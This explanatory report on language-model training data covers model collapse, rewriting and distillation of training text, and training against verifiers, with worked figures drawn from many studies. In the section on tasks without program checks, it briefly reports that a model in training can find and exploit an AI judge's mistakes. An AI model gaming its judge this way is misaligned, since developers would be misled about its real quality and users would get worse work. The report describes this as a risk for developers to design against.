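Other predictions take a lot of computation but not an impossible amount. A web page might give a chess position and then the move that a chess program chose after a long search. A model usually can't do the whole search in the fixed number of steps it has for each token. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a network might need s layers to imitate a program that runs for s steps, although networks sometimes find shortcuts. Writing out intermediate steps may give a model enough computation for chess or long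 multiplication, but probably not for the primes.

Even a few pages with prime factors would keep a model from meeting the strictest standard for full simulation. If such pages appear once in every million tokens and a model loses 500 bits on each, the average excess is 0.0005 bits per token, about 35 times what that standard allows.

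## What happens when models are trained on their own output

Developers who keep collecting web pages will train new models partly on the output of older ones, since somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of pages already contain AI writing. If this continues for many generations of models, rare content and variety can disappear from their output, which researchers call model collapse. Researchers mostly agree on how it works but disagree about whether it still happens when human text stays in the training data, partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things.

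### How a rare word disappears

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 of human text is a certain word. A very simple model counts the tokens in a sample of 1,000 and uses their frequencies as its probabilities. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the word is missing from the sample, the model trained on it gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it. Each later model learns only from 1,000 tokens written by the one before, so it can't bring the word back. If the word does get into the sample, it may appear only once or twice, and the next sample may miss it. By the tenth sample, the word has vanished in about 84% of runs.

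Averaged over many runs, the word's frequency stays at one in 1,000, because it becomes much more common in a few runs. But each run eventually ends with a single word filling the whole text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this must happen to any list of possible outcomes when each model learns only from the previous model's output. The chance that a particular outcome survives equals its original probability, so our word survives in one run in 1,000.

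The final state takes many rounds to reach. With samples of 1,000 tokens, the chance that two randomly chosen tokens differ falls by only about a thousandth in each round, but the rare word has probably disappeared after two rounds. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original text and usually has much less variety.

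A larger sample is less likely to miss any given word. If a word is expected to appear ten times, the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000. But larger samples also include rarer words and facts, and at any sample size, those expected to appear about once may be missed.

Besides limited samples, rare content can be lost because a model can't represent the true frequencies or because training fails to find the best parameters. Developers also often set models to skip very unlikely tokens, or to favour likely ones more than their probabilities justify, because this avoids many mistakes. These settings remove rare content from the output even when the model has learned it perfectly.

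### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a paper in Nature. They started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. This produced a dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They continued to a ninth generation and ran each experiment five times.

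The paper reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the later models were trained on none of the original articles, the paper reports that perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose "from 20 to 28", which would be an increase in loss of 0.34 nats per token. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, there was only "minor degradation", although those models also trained for ten epochs instead of five.

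The figures are a little hard to interpret, because the paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the model trained on the real articles. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before the extra training on WikiText-2. So unless performance declined much more than it seems, even the later generations had learned a good deal about this collection from generated text.

The samples look worse than the averages. The initial model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled architectural history. The ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Successive generations produced more and more text to which the initial model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

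The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice in one respect, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so narrows the text in every round. It was mild in another, because every generated passage began from a real one. The researchers also tried discouraging repeated phrases, in case repetition was causing the collapse, but this made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

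### Keeping the original text

Developers don't usually delete their old data when they collect more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two methods, replacing the training text in each round and adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories. Each model then wrote a dataset of the same size, 470 million tokens, for the next round.

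When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the researchers kept all the stories, the loss stayed the same or fell. This held for every model size tested and for two settings of how random the models' word choices were. Having more text doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. The falling loss may partly reflect longer training, since the models trained on all the stories took more training steps in each round.

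Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Each round fits the weights, uses them to generate new answers with random noise, and fits again to all the data so far. If there are d weights, T examples per round and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of the nth model is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

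If each round's data are added to the earlier data, the newest data are only 1/i of the total by round i, so their noise shifts the weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Summed over any number of rounds, this error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from the first round. If new data replace the earlier data instead, every round adds as much error as the first, and the total after n rounds is n times as large.

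| Training data in each round | Error of the 10th model | Error of the 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output, amount growing each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The errors are multiples of the error of a model trained only on the original data. Word counts follow nearly the same pattern. If the original 1,000 tokens stay in our simple model's training data, no word in them can disappear, and the expected squared error in each word's frequency is at most 1.64 times that from the original sample.

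The theorem assumes that the original data stay in the dataset forever and that each round adds the same amount of data. It also assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent of one another and equally variable, and that the generated answers have the same noise as real ones. A model that avoids unlikely outputs would break the last assumption. Even under these conditions, the final model's error is up to 64% higher than it would be without the generated data.

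Image models did worse than the small language models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of them on photographs of celebrities, and the error rose slowly even when they kept the original photographs in the training data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Other theories use different assumptions and reach different limits on the amount of generated text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses a simple next-token predictor and concludes that there should be considerably less generated text than original text to avoid collapse. In Gerstgrasser's setting, there can be a hundred times more generated text than original text without collapse.

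### A fixed share of generated data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argued that mixing doesn't solve the problem. They also studied linear regression, but in their version a fixed share of the data follows a slightly different rule from the rest, and the researchers let the whole dataset grow without limit. In the simplest case, if s is the generated share and n is the total number of examples, the error is approximately

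σ²d/n + s²c²,

where c² measures how much the generated data differ from the real data. More data shrink the first term but not the second. The error therefore stops falling at s²c² unless the generated share itself falls towards zero. Giving generated examples less weight doesn't avoid this either, because the best weight for them also approaches zero as the dataset grows.

The paper is best known for the claim that as little as 1% generated data can cause collapse. The theorem has no threshold, so any fixed share can do so, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with a figure of 0.1%. But the floor depends on the square of the share, so a small share gives a very low floor. With σ² = 1 and c² = 1, which the paper treats as very poor data, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.01. The ordinary error falls to that level at 100 examples per weight, where the generated data doubles the error.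 With a 1% share, the floor is 0.0001, and the generated data doubles the error only at 10,000 examples per weight.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit over successive rounds of training, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as the point where larger datasets stop improving the model. A model whose error levels off at 1.64 times its starting value has collapsed by the second definition but not the first, so both theorems can be true. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found other meanings in the literature, such as output that shrinks to a few typical forms or exaggerates the quirks of earlier models.

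The definition used by Dohmatob and colleagues is more relevant to how closely models can approach the irreducible loss. A developer who wants generated text to make up for a shortage of human text needs the loss to keep falling, so a guarantee that it won't grow without bound is of limited use.

However, linear regression probably exaggerates the problem for language models. It uses a single set of weights for all the data, so the result is a compromise between the real rule and the false one. But a language model can predict one continuation for a page that reads like chatbot output and another for a page that reads like a diary. Also, Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data that differ from the test data as synthetic. By that standard, computer code is synthetic when the test is ordinary prose, yet adding code did not harm language scores in Muennighoff's experiments.

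Their own experiments with language models showed a weaker effect than the theorem describes. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories, had it write more stories, and mixed those with the originals. With moderate amounts of generated text, the loss mainly fell more slowly, though the researchers expected it to level off eventually.

### Experiments since 2025

Later work has mostly looked at conditions between replacing all the earlier data and keeping all of it. *Collapse or Thrive*, a 2025 conference paper, confirmed that replacement leads to collapse and that keeping everything prevents the loss from growing without limit. It also tested a case in which developers keep everything but can train on only a fixed amount in each round. Human text then made up a shrinking share of the training data as generated text accumulated, and the models gradually got worse.

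Parker's news story *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (September 2026) described a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* and said that a new training method let models tolerate over 2.3 times more generated data. The study appears to be one that Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues first released as *ForTIFAI* (2025).

The experiment was partly a response to Schaeffer and colleagues, who had criticized many collapse experiments for using unrealistic conditions. It used Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters and had six stages of training. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added a fresh batch of human writing. The human-written share of the text fell from 100% to about 15%.

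Their method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Models tend to be unusually confident about text they wrote, so this removes much of that text's influence. To measure the benefit, the researchers asked the models questions about the oldest part of the text, which had been rewritten most often. Accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, but only after about three rewritings with the new method, hence the figure of 2.3. That figure compares numbers of rounds in one test and doesn't measure what share of generated text models can safely be trained on. The conclusion of the 2025 version puts the gain at 1.7.

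The broader results are less impressive. For the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text, the average score on tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training, and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the new method. Scores were higher with the new method at both the start and the end, but the decline was about the same. Some of it may come from training for ten epochs per stage on a small collection, rather than from the generated text.

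In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became much more confident. The entropy of its answers fell by 60% over four rounds, and its accuracy on the 20% of test questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

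This narrowing wasn't an unavoidable result of learning from its own output. If y is an answer drawn exactly from the model's probabilities p(y), the average push that training gives the parameters is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Here ∇ stands for the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise a quantity fastest. Sumit and colleagues traced the narrowing to two choices in their setup. The model trained on each answer twice, and it avoided unlikely tokens when writing. When they removed both, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4, though they ran this version only once.

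Rare content can disappear even when its frequency has no average tendency to rise or fall, as the rare word does in most runs of the counting example. But the experiment suggests that much of the rapid narrowing in earlier studies came from how the models generated text and were trained, which developers can change.

The most optimistic recent result concerns statistical models much simpler than language models. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports a proof that a family of models trained only on their own output always collapses under standard training, and that a single outside data point prevents this, no matter how much generated data there is. The researchers haven't yet tested this on large neural networks. Preventing collapse here means keeping some variety in the output. That is a much weaker goal than keeping the original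 variety, which can include thousands of rare words that one data point can't preserve.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that a chain of simple networks, each trained on the previous one's output, can converge on a stable, structured dataset, which may differ from the one they started with.

### Which experiment real training resembles

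No major developer is known to pre-train each new model only on text written by the previous one. The closest practice is probably to fine-tune a model repeatedly on its own answers, as in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues. Developers who do this can return to the original model if the results get worse.

Pre-training on web pages is closer to keeping everything. Developers still have copies of pages from before ChatGPT, and people still write new ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't include new human text after the first round, so their test was harder than reality in this respect. Fresh text helps a lot in the counting example. If 10% of every new sample comes from human writing, the expected squared error in a word's frequency levels off at about five times that of a single human sample, and a lost word can return.

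However, limited computing power makes the case with a fixed training budget more realistic. A developer who trains on 30 trillion tokens drawn at random from a growing web will get less human text each year if machines write a growing share of it. Choosing older pages would avoid this, but they contain nothing about recent events.

Machine-written pages that get past a developer's filters resemble the fixed share of machine-written text in *Strong Model Collapse*. In that theory, even an imperfect filter helps a lot. If 20% of the pages are machine-written and a filter removes nine in ten of those without removing any human ones, machine-written pages make up 2.4% of what remains, and the floor on the error falls by a factor of about 67. The text that gets through may also be less harmful, because people often edit or select what they publish. None of the main experiments included this kind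 of selection, or web text written by many different models.

Developers who generate training text on purpose usually keep the human originals and often base the new text on them. Yu and Xiong (2026) found in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* that rewrites checked against their source documents didn't narrow towards a few typical forms. Unlike the text in the loops described above, each rewrite starts from a human document and not from an earlier rewrite.

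### What happens to rare text

Collapse matters most for full simulation when it affects rare content. Mistakes on rare tokens, like the culprit's name in the detective novel, hardly change the average loss, so the losses that Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured on simple stories could easily have stayed stable despite such damage.

An earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), deals with rare content directly. It assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common item (a word, fact or skill) is proportional to 1/i^β, a pattern similar to that of words in real text. The model is a lookup table that answers correctly for every item it has seen and no others.

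With β = 1.5, one of the values in the paper, a model trained on a million examples learns roughly the 5,000 most common items. The rest make up about 1% of real cases. If this model generates the training data for another, the new model will fail on at least that 1%, even with a trillion generated examples. Each further generation trained only on the previous one's output adds about the same amount of error.

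In this theory, the error stays flat as human text is added until the human part of the mix is about as large as the dataset that trained the generating model, and then it starts to fall again. After that, the new model does about as well as if it had been trained on the human part alone. Generated data can help before that point, when human examples are scarce and the generating model was trained on many more of them.

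Specialised human text helps only if it covers the missing items. Most of these rank just below the 5,000 most common, so text about extremely rare subjects leaves them out. A developer would have to know roughly how common an item must be for the generating model to know it.

The researchers found similar effects in real networks. They trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task in which large divisors are rare. A model trained only on that transformer's output failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned. They also trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on successive generations of Wikipedia-style text, and each generation of the model learned less from the same amount of text. Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Ordinary text doesn't have a single correct continuation, so the recovery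 should be less complete than in the lookup table, and the paper's simulations of random text support this.

Rare text written before 2022 is fairly safe as long as developers keep it and continue to train on it. New rare text is at greater risk because AI writing has spread most on obscure websites, which are probably also where much of the local and specialised writing appears. If a small town's only news site switches to generated articles, its older pages will still be in the archives, but the details of later events there may never be written down.

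## Rewritten, distilled and checked model output as training text

Developers who deliberately generate training text can rewrite human documents, have a stronger model write the text, or use a program to reject wrong answers. The added information then comes from the documents, what the stronger model learned, or the checking program.

### Rewriting human documents

A developer can ask a language model to rewrite a document as, say, a tutorial, a Wikipedia-style article or a set of questions and answers, and then train a new model on both versions. Yu and Xiong give the example of a sentence stating that the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion, came out of the US military in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewritten version is a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer. It adds no new fact, but the new model has to predict the same fact in a different context.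 According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have all reported heavy use of rewriting or clear gains from it.

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote unfiltered web pages for use as training text. At the larger amounts of text, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages needed a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web pages alone. Training on rewrites alone did no better than training on web pages alone.

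We can work out from this how many human tokens one rewritten token replaced. If web pages alone need k tokens for each token of a mixture, and a share s of the mixture is rewritten, the answer is

(k − (1 − s)) / s.

When a third of the training tokens are rewrites, a fivefold saving means each rewritten token replaced 13 web tokens, and a tenfold saving means it replaced 28. The results in *BeyondWeb* imply a similar figure. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40% rewrites, needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the test scores it got from 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web pages, so each rewritten token replaced about 18 web tokens.

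These figures are so high partly because the web pages were poor, and developers already discard most pages of that kind. Yu and Xiong started from well-filtered pages and got a much lower figure. They used reinforcement learning to train a small rewriting model to write clearly, stay faithful to its source and cover whatever the model being trained on its output hadn't yet learned. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated more text. In one experiment, they turned 2.2 billion tokens of human text into 56.8 billion tokens of originals, repeats and rewrites, and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on them. It scored as well as would be expected from 57.4 billion fresh human tokens, so each training token was worth about one fresh token. Repetition alone was worth 15.5 billion fresh tokens. In their other experiments, rewriting was worth between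 3.4 and 8.6 times as much as repetition.

The model trained on fresh text still did better on HellaSwag, scoring 52.6% against 49.2% for the one trained with rewrites, although their average scores were nearly equal. In HellaSwag, a model picks the best ending to a passage, which probably makes it the closest of the nine tests to text prediction.

Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out documents and were the least optimistic. By their formula, if a developer uses the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and rewrites each document once, a rewritten token is worth 0.99 fresh tokens for a model with 30 million parameters and 0.54 for one with 600 million. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, well beyond the size of the models they trained, the formula gives a value of almost zero.

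| Study | Human text it replaced | Measure | Human tokens per rewritten token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web pages | Loss | 13 to 28 |
| *BeyondWeb* | Lightly filtered web pages | Test scores | 18 |
| Yu and Xiong, 1.1 billion parameters | Well-filtered web pages | Test scores | about 1 |
| Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | Curated collection | Loss | 0.54 |
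| Qin and colleagues, 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) | Curated collection | Loss | 0.03 |

### The best mixture, and where the gains level off

Kang and colleagues used about 400 more models to look for the best share of rewrites, which settled at around 30%. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the computing power that rewriting takes. With plenty of human text available, the best share for predicting general text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². Rewriting takes up less of the budget as the model being trained gets larger. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%.

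The best share of rewrites in the training text is higher when human text is scarce relative to computing power. Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on only 5 billion tokens of human text, plus rewrites. The best share was 13% with enough computing power for three passes over the human text, and 71% with enough for 24 passes.

Larger rewriting models soon stop producing better training text. Kang and colleagues got better text from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better overall, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. In *BeyondWeb*, models trained on the rewritten text scored 47.3% when the rewriter had 1 billion parameters, 48.8% when it had 3 billion and 49.2% when it had 8 billion. Of four rewriters from different developers, the one that scored lowest on tests itself produced the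 best training text. Variety mattered more in long training runs, where the gains from rewriting everything in one style levelled off.

If rewrites helped mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, better-informed rewriters should have been more useful. Roberts and colleagues tested this more directly by making each rewriter the same size as the model it would write for and training it on the same 5 billion tokens. The only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a much stronger model. Training with the rewrites still beat the best run on human text alone at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, so most of the gain must have come from better use of the original documents. Some of this gain may overlap with the gain from stronger weight decay, since rewrites and weight decay both delay overfitting. The gain was also flattening out. For the largest model, raising the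 computing power from 21 passes' worth to 24 lowered the best loss by only about 0.4%.

Faithfulness to the source helps too. Yu and Xiong's generator was faithful in 34.8% of its reformatted texts before its extra training and in 96.1% afterwards. When they trained it without a reward for faithfulness, the resulting training text was worth 13.8 billion fresh tokens, compared with 34.1 billion with the reward.

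Qin and colleagues projected that rewriting stops helping at 7 billion parameters, but it helped a model of 22 billion parameters that Roberts and colleagues trained. The model's average loss over 16 sources of text was 0.983 bits per byte when trained with 32% rewrites and 1.061 when trained without them. A third of that improvement came from computer code, which was scarce in the human text and plentiful in the rewriter's training data. On the eight sources consisting of Wikipedia, news, scientific papers and cleaned web pages, the average improvement was 0.0065 bits per byte, or less than 1%. On C4, a standard web collection, the model with rewrites was very slightly worse. Both groups could therefore be right. Rewriting may barely improve a large model's predictions of the kinds of text it already has, but improve them a lot where the rewriter's training data covered material that the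 human text lacks.

Experiments with rewritten text also give more reason to doubt that E, the fitted floor in scaling laws, is the true irreducible loss. Kang and colleagues estimated E separately for each training mixture and got lower values for nearly all the mixtures that included rewrites than for web pages alone. They tested every model on the same human text, whose true irreducible loss can't depend on what a model was trained on, so at least some of these values of E must include loss that better training would remove.

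### Learning from a stronger model

When the rewriting model adds its own knowledge to the text, rewriting becomes distillation, with the rewriter as teacher and the new model as student. The added information comes from the teacher's training data and the computing power used to learn from it.

On computer code, training on rewrites closed about 70% of the gap in loss between the 22-billion-parameter student and the rewriter. The student's loss was 1.106 bits per byte without rewrites and 0.694 with them, while the rewriter's was 0.511.

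Roberts and colleagues emphasise that their model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with a tenth of the computing power. But the model trained without rewrites also beat the rewriter on six of those ten. On the other four, training on rewrites put the model ahead by at most 0.008 bits per byte. A student model can outperform its teacher if it also trains on other text, but the teacher's output alone contains no information about the world that the teacher never learned. Distillation can therefore help a developer catch up with the best models cheaply, but it can't by itself produce a model with more knowledge than those models have.

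Asking a model to write textbooks from memory is also distillation, and the results so far are mediocre. Kang and colleagues found that training on such textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages. In *BeyondWeb*, training on textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a large model gave a test score of 47.1%, while training on a smaller model's plain summaries of web pages gave 46.7%.

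Distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026. Three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

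Reuters reported in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the US government. An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

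These accounts are hard to choose between because the Chinese companies don't publish how much of their training text came from American models. Without access to new American models, Chinese progress would slow sharply if the US official is right, and less if the other two are. Neither account suggests that distillation could put the Chinese companies ahead.

### Generate, check and train

A model trained with a verifier can surpass both its training text and its teachers. As in the reinforcement learning described earlier, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and often makes the failed ones less likely.

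DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi this way, without any human games. It played against itself, almost at random at first. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and training adjusted its neural network to favor the moves that the search favored and to predict the winner. The rules of the game determined who won, so AlphaZero could train entirely on its own output and become much stronger than any human player.

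For mathematics, the check may compare the model's final answer with a known one, and for code it may run a set of tests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which every token of a correct response gets a score of +1 and every token of an incorrect one gets −1. The training program typically subtracts the average score of the attempts, so each response is scored relative to the others.

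If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, keeping only the correct attempts makes each correct answer 1,000 times more probable. The check therefore adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, as much as a person can add by picking the best of 1,024 samples. At this success rate, each pass-or-fail verdict carries 0.0114 bits on average, so 1,000 verdicts carry 11.4 bits, which is close to the first figure.

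Ten bits is only about as much information as four tokens of ordinary text, at the Chinchilla law's irreducible loss of 2.4 bits per token. Solving a million such problems would take a billion attempts and supply about 1.25 megabytes. But all of that information is about which reasoning leads to correct answers. A model would otherwise have to pick out the correct reasoning from text full of mistakes.

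The rules of logic already determine whether a proof is valid, so a learner with unlimited computing power could work these bits out for itself, as with the board game whose rules fit on a page. But a laboratory test of a drug that a model has proposed would give even that learner new information, because nobody could have worked out the result from existing text.

### Whether checked training teaches anything new

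The gains can build on one another. Once a model solves its old problems one time in ten, some problems that used to take it a million attempts may take about a thousand. But it learns nothing from problems it never solves, because every attempt gets the same score, which becomes zero when the average is subtracted.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly brings out what a model can already do. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that models got better at problems they already tended to solve and worse at those they had rarely solved. Their answers also increasingly resembled those the original model was likely to give. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several well-known gains shrank a lot or disappeared when researchers compared models with equal budgets and accounted for test questions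 that had leaked into the training data. The paper still concludes that the method works where answers can be checked.

In an experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose steeply as it learned to write long worked solutions more often. Such solutions had been rare in its training examples. The researchers think that later, slower gains went beyond those examples.

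Mathematical results from late 2026 are much stronger evidence that models can go beyond what people have written. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23. The theorem establishes that no method can calculate the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s. AI wrote both proofs, and both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

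A day later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reports in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" that the disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

No human text contained these proofs, so the models can't have reproduced them from their training text. Developers train such models partly on checked mathematics and code, but they haven't disclosed how much of the ability comes from that training, how much from human papers and how much from long searches when the models are used. The proofs therefore show only what the three can do together.

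### Better at tasks, often worse at predicting text

A model that can settle whether VP ≠ VNP, an open problem in mathematics, needn't be any better at predicting a newspaper, because rewarding correct answers is different from minimising log loss. Suppose the next word in a diary is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.97 bits, the lowest possible. If it samples a word from them and gets a point for a match, it will score 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, on average. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 99.9% will score 60%, so training on points would favour it even though its loss is 4.0 bits.

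*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Llama and Qwen models trained on mathematics. Rewarding only correct answers raised the success rate, but the models became far worse at predicting the reference answers than models trained directly on those answers. Rewarding the log probability of the reference answer, given the model's reasoning, led to a success rate at least as high and much better predictions. This suggests that the choice of reward caused most of the loss in prediction.

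Training on human ratings has a similar effect. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions trained on such ratings to act as assistants. The assistants predicted text worse on all nine collections tested, including web pages, news and even conversations with assistants. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap. Li and colleagues think the conflict between acting as an assistant and predicting text may be fundamental, because a model has to make its own next steps predictable to write a long, coherent answer, but to predict other people's writing it has to stay as uncertain as that writing warrants.

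Newer models show the same pattern when they predict what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models, which have only had pre-training, with the finished versions developers make from them. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the difference grew from one generation to the next, even as the base models improved.

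*SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were more accurate on questions where most people agree, and base models on questions where opinions vary. We would expect this from the diary example, because a model that favours the most common answer loses little accuracy when nearly everyone gives that answer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) also reviews earlier findings that training on human ratings narrows the range of opinions a model expresses, and that models often predict that people will behave more rationally than people actually do.

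There is a mathematical reason to expect some loss. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting probabilities, π₀. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then to choose each response y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π₀ already matches human behaviour exactly, any reward that differs between responses makes the match worse. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) makes this argument, but also finds that modest further training on human behaviour can restore much of the likeness. That is more encouraging than what Li and colleagues found for text, perhaps because the newer study tested how people respond and not how well models predict whole documents.

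A developer can also keep the base model and use it whenever prediction matters, so training on checked output needn't reduce the developer's ability to predict text. But there is little sign that such training improves prediction.

### Using human text as the verifier

Models might predict text better if training rewarded them for reasoning that improves their predictions. For example, a model could reason before predicting the last page of a detective novel, and training could reward it according to the probability it then gave the real ending. Training would still check the model against human text, and the model might learn more from each page. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys several rewards of this kind.

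Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried it on long answers and written proofs that no program could grade. The models soon cut their reasoning to almost nothing, and their predictions were only about as good as after ordinary fine-tuning. Attempts to preserve the reasoning made the results worse. The models were from 2024, and most of the answers may have needed little reasoning, so better models and harder texts might give a different result. For now, this result gives no reason to think that reasoning brings models closer to the irreducible loss on ordinary writing.

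### Where no program can check the answer

No program can tell whether an essay is wise or why a friendship ended, so developers often use another model as the judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model in training can find and exploit that model's mistakes more easily than a fixed program's, and advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can.

AI judges can also misjudge the quality of writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that they consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent text from models. A model trained to score well with them would learn to write worse, and probably less like a person. The researchers are trying to train a judge that recognises expert writing, which means going back to human examples.

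Some checks need neither a judge nor a known answer. For example, a model can translate a sentence into another language and back, and get a reward if the meaning survives. This tests consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake in both directions will pass. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explores learned verification for problems without exact reference answers, but a learned verifier that shares the model's misconceptions can also accept its mistakes.

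Full simulation depends heavily on these domains, because most writing is about people and events. Better logic might help a model interpret a witness statement or a diary, but it can't supply what the writer left out. The most general way to check a prediction about people is to compare it with what they later do and write. A developer can have a model predict next month's newspapers, but has to wait until they appear to score it.
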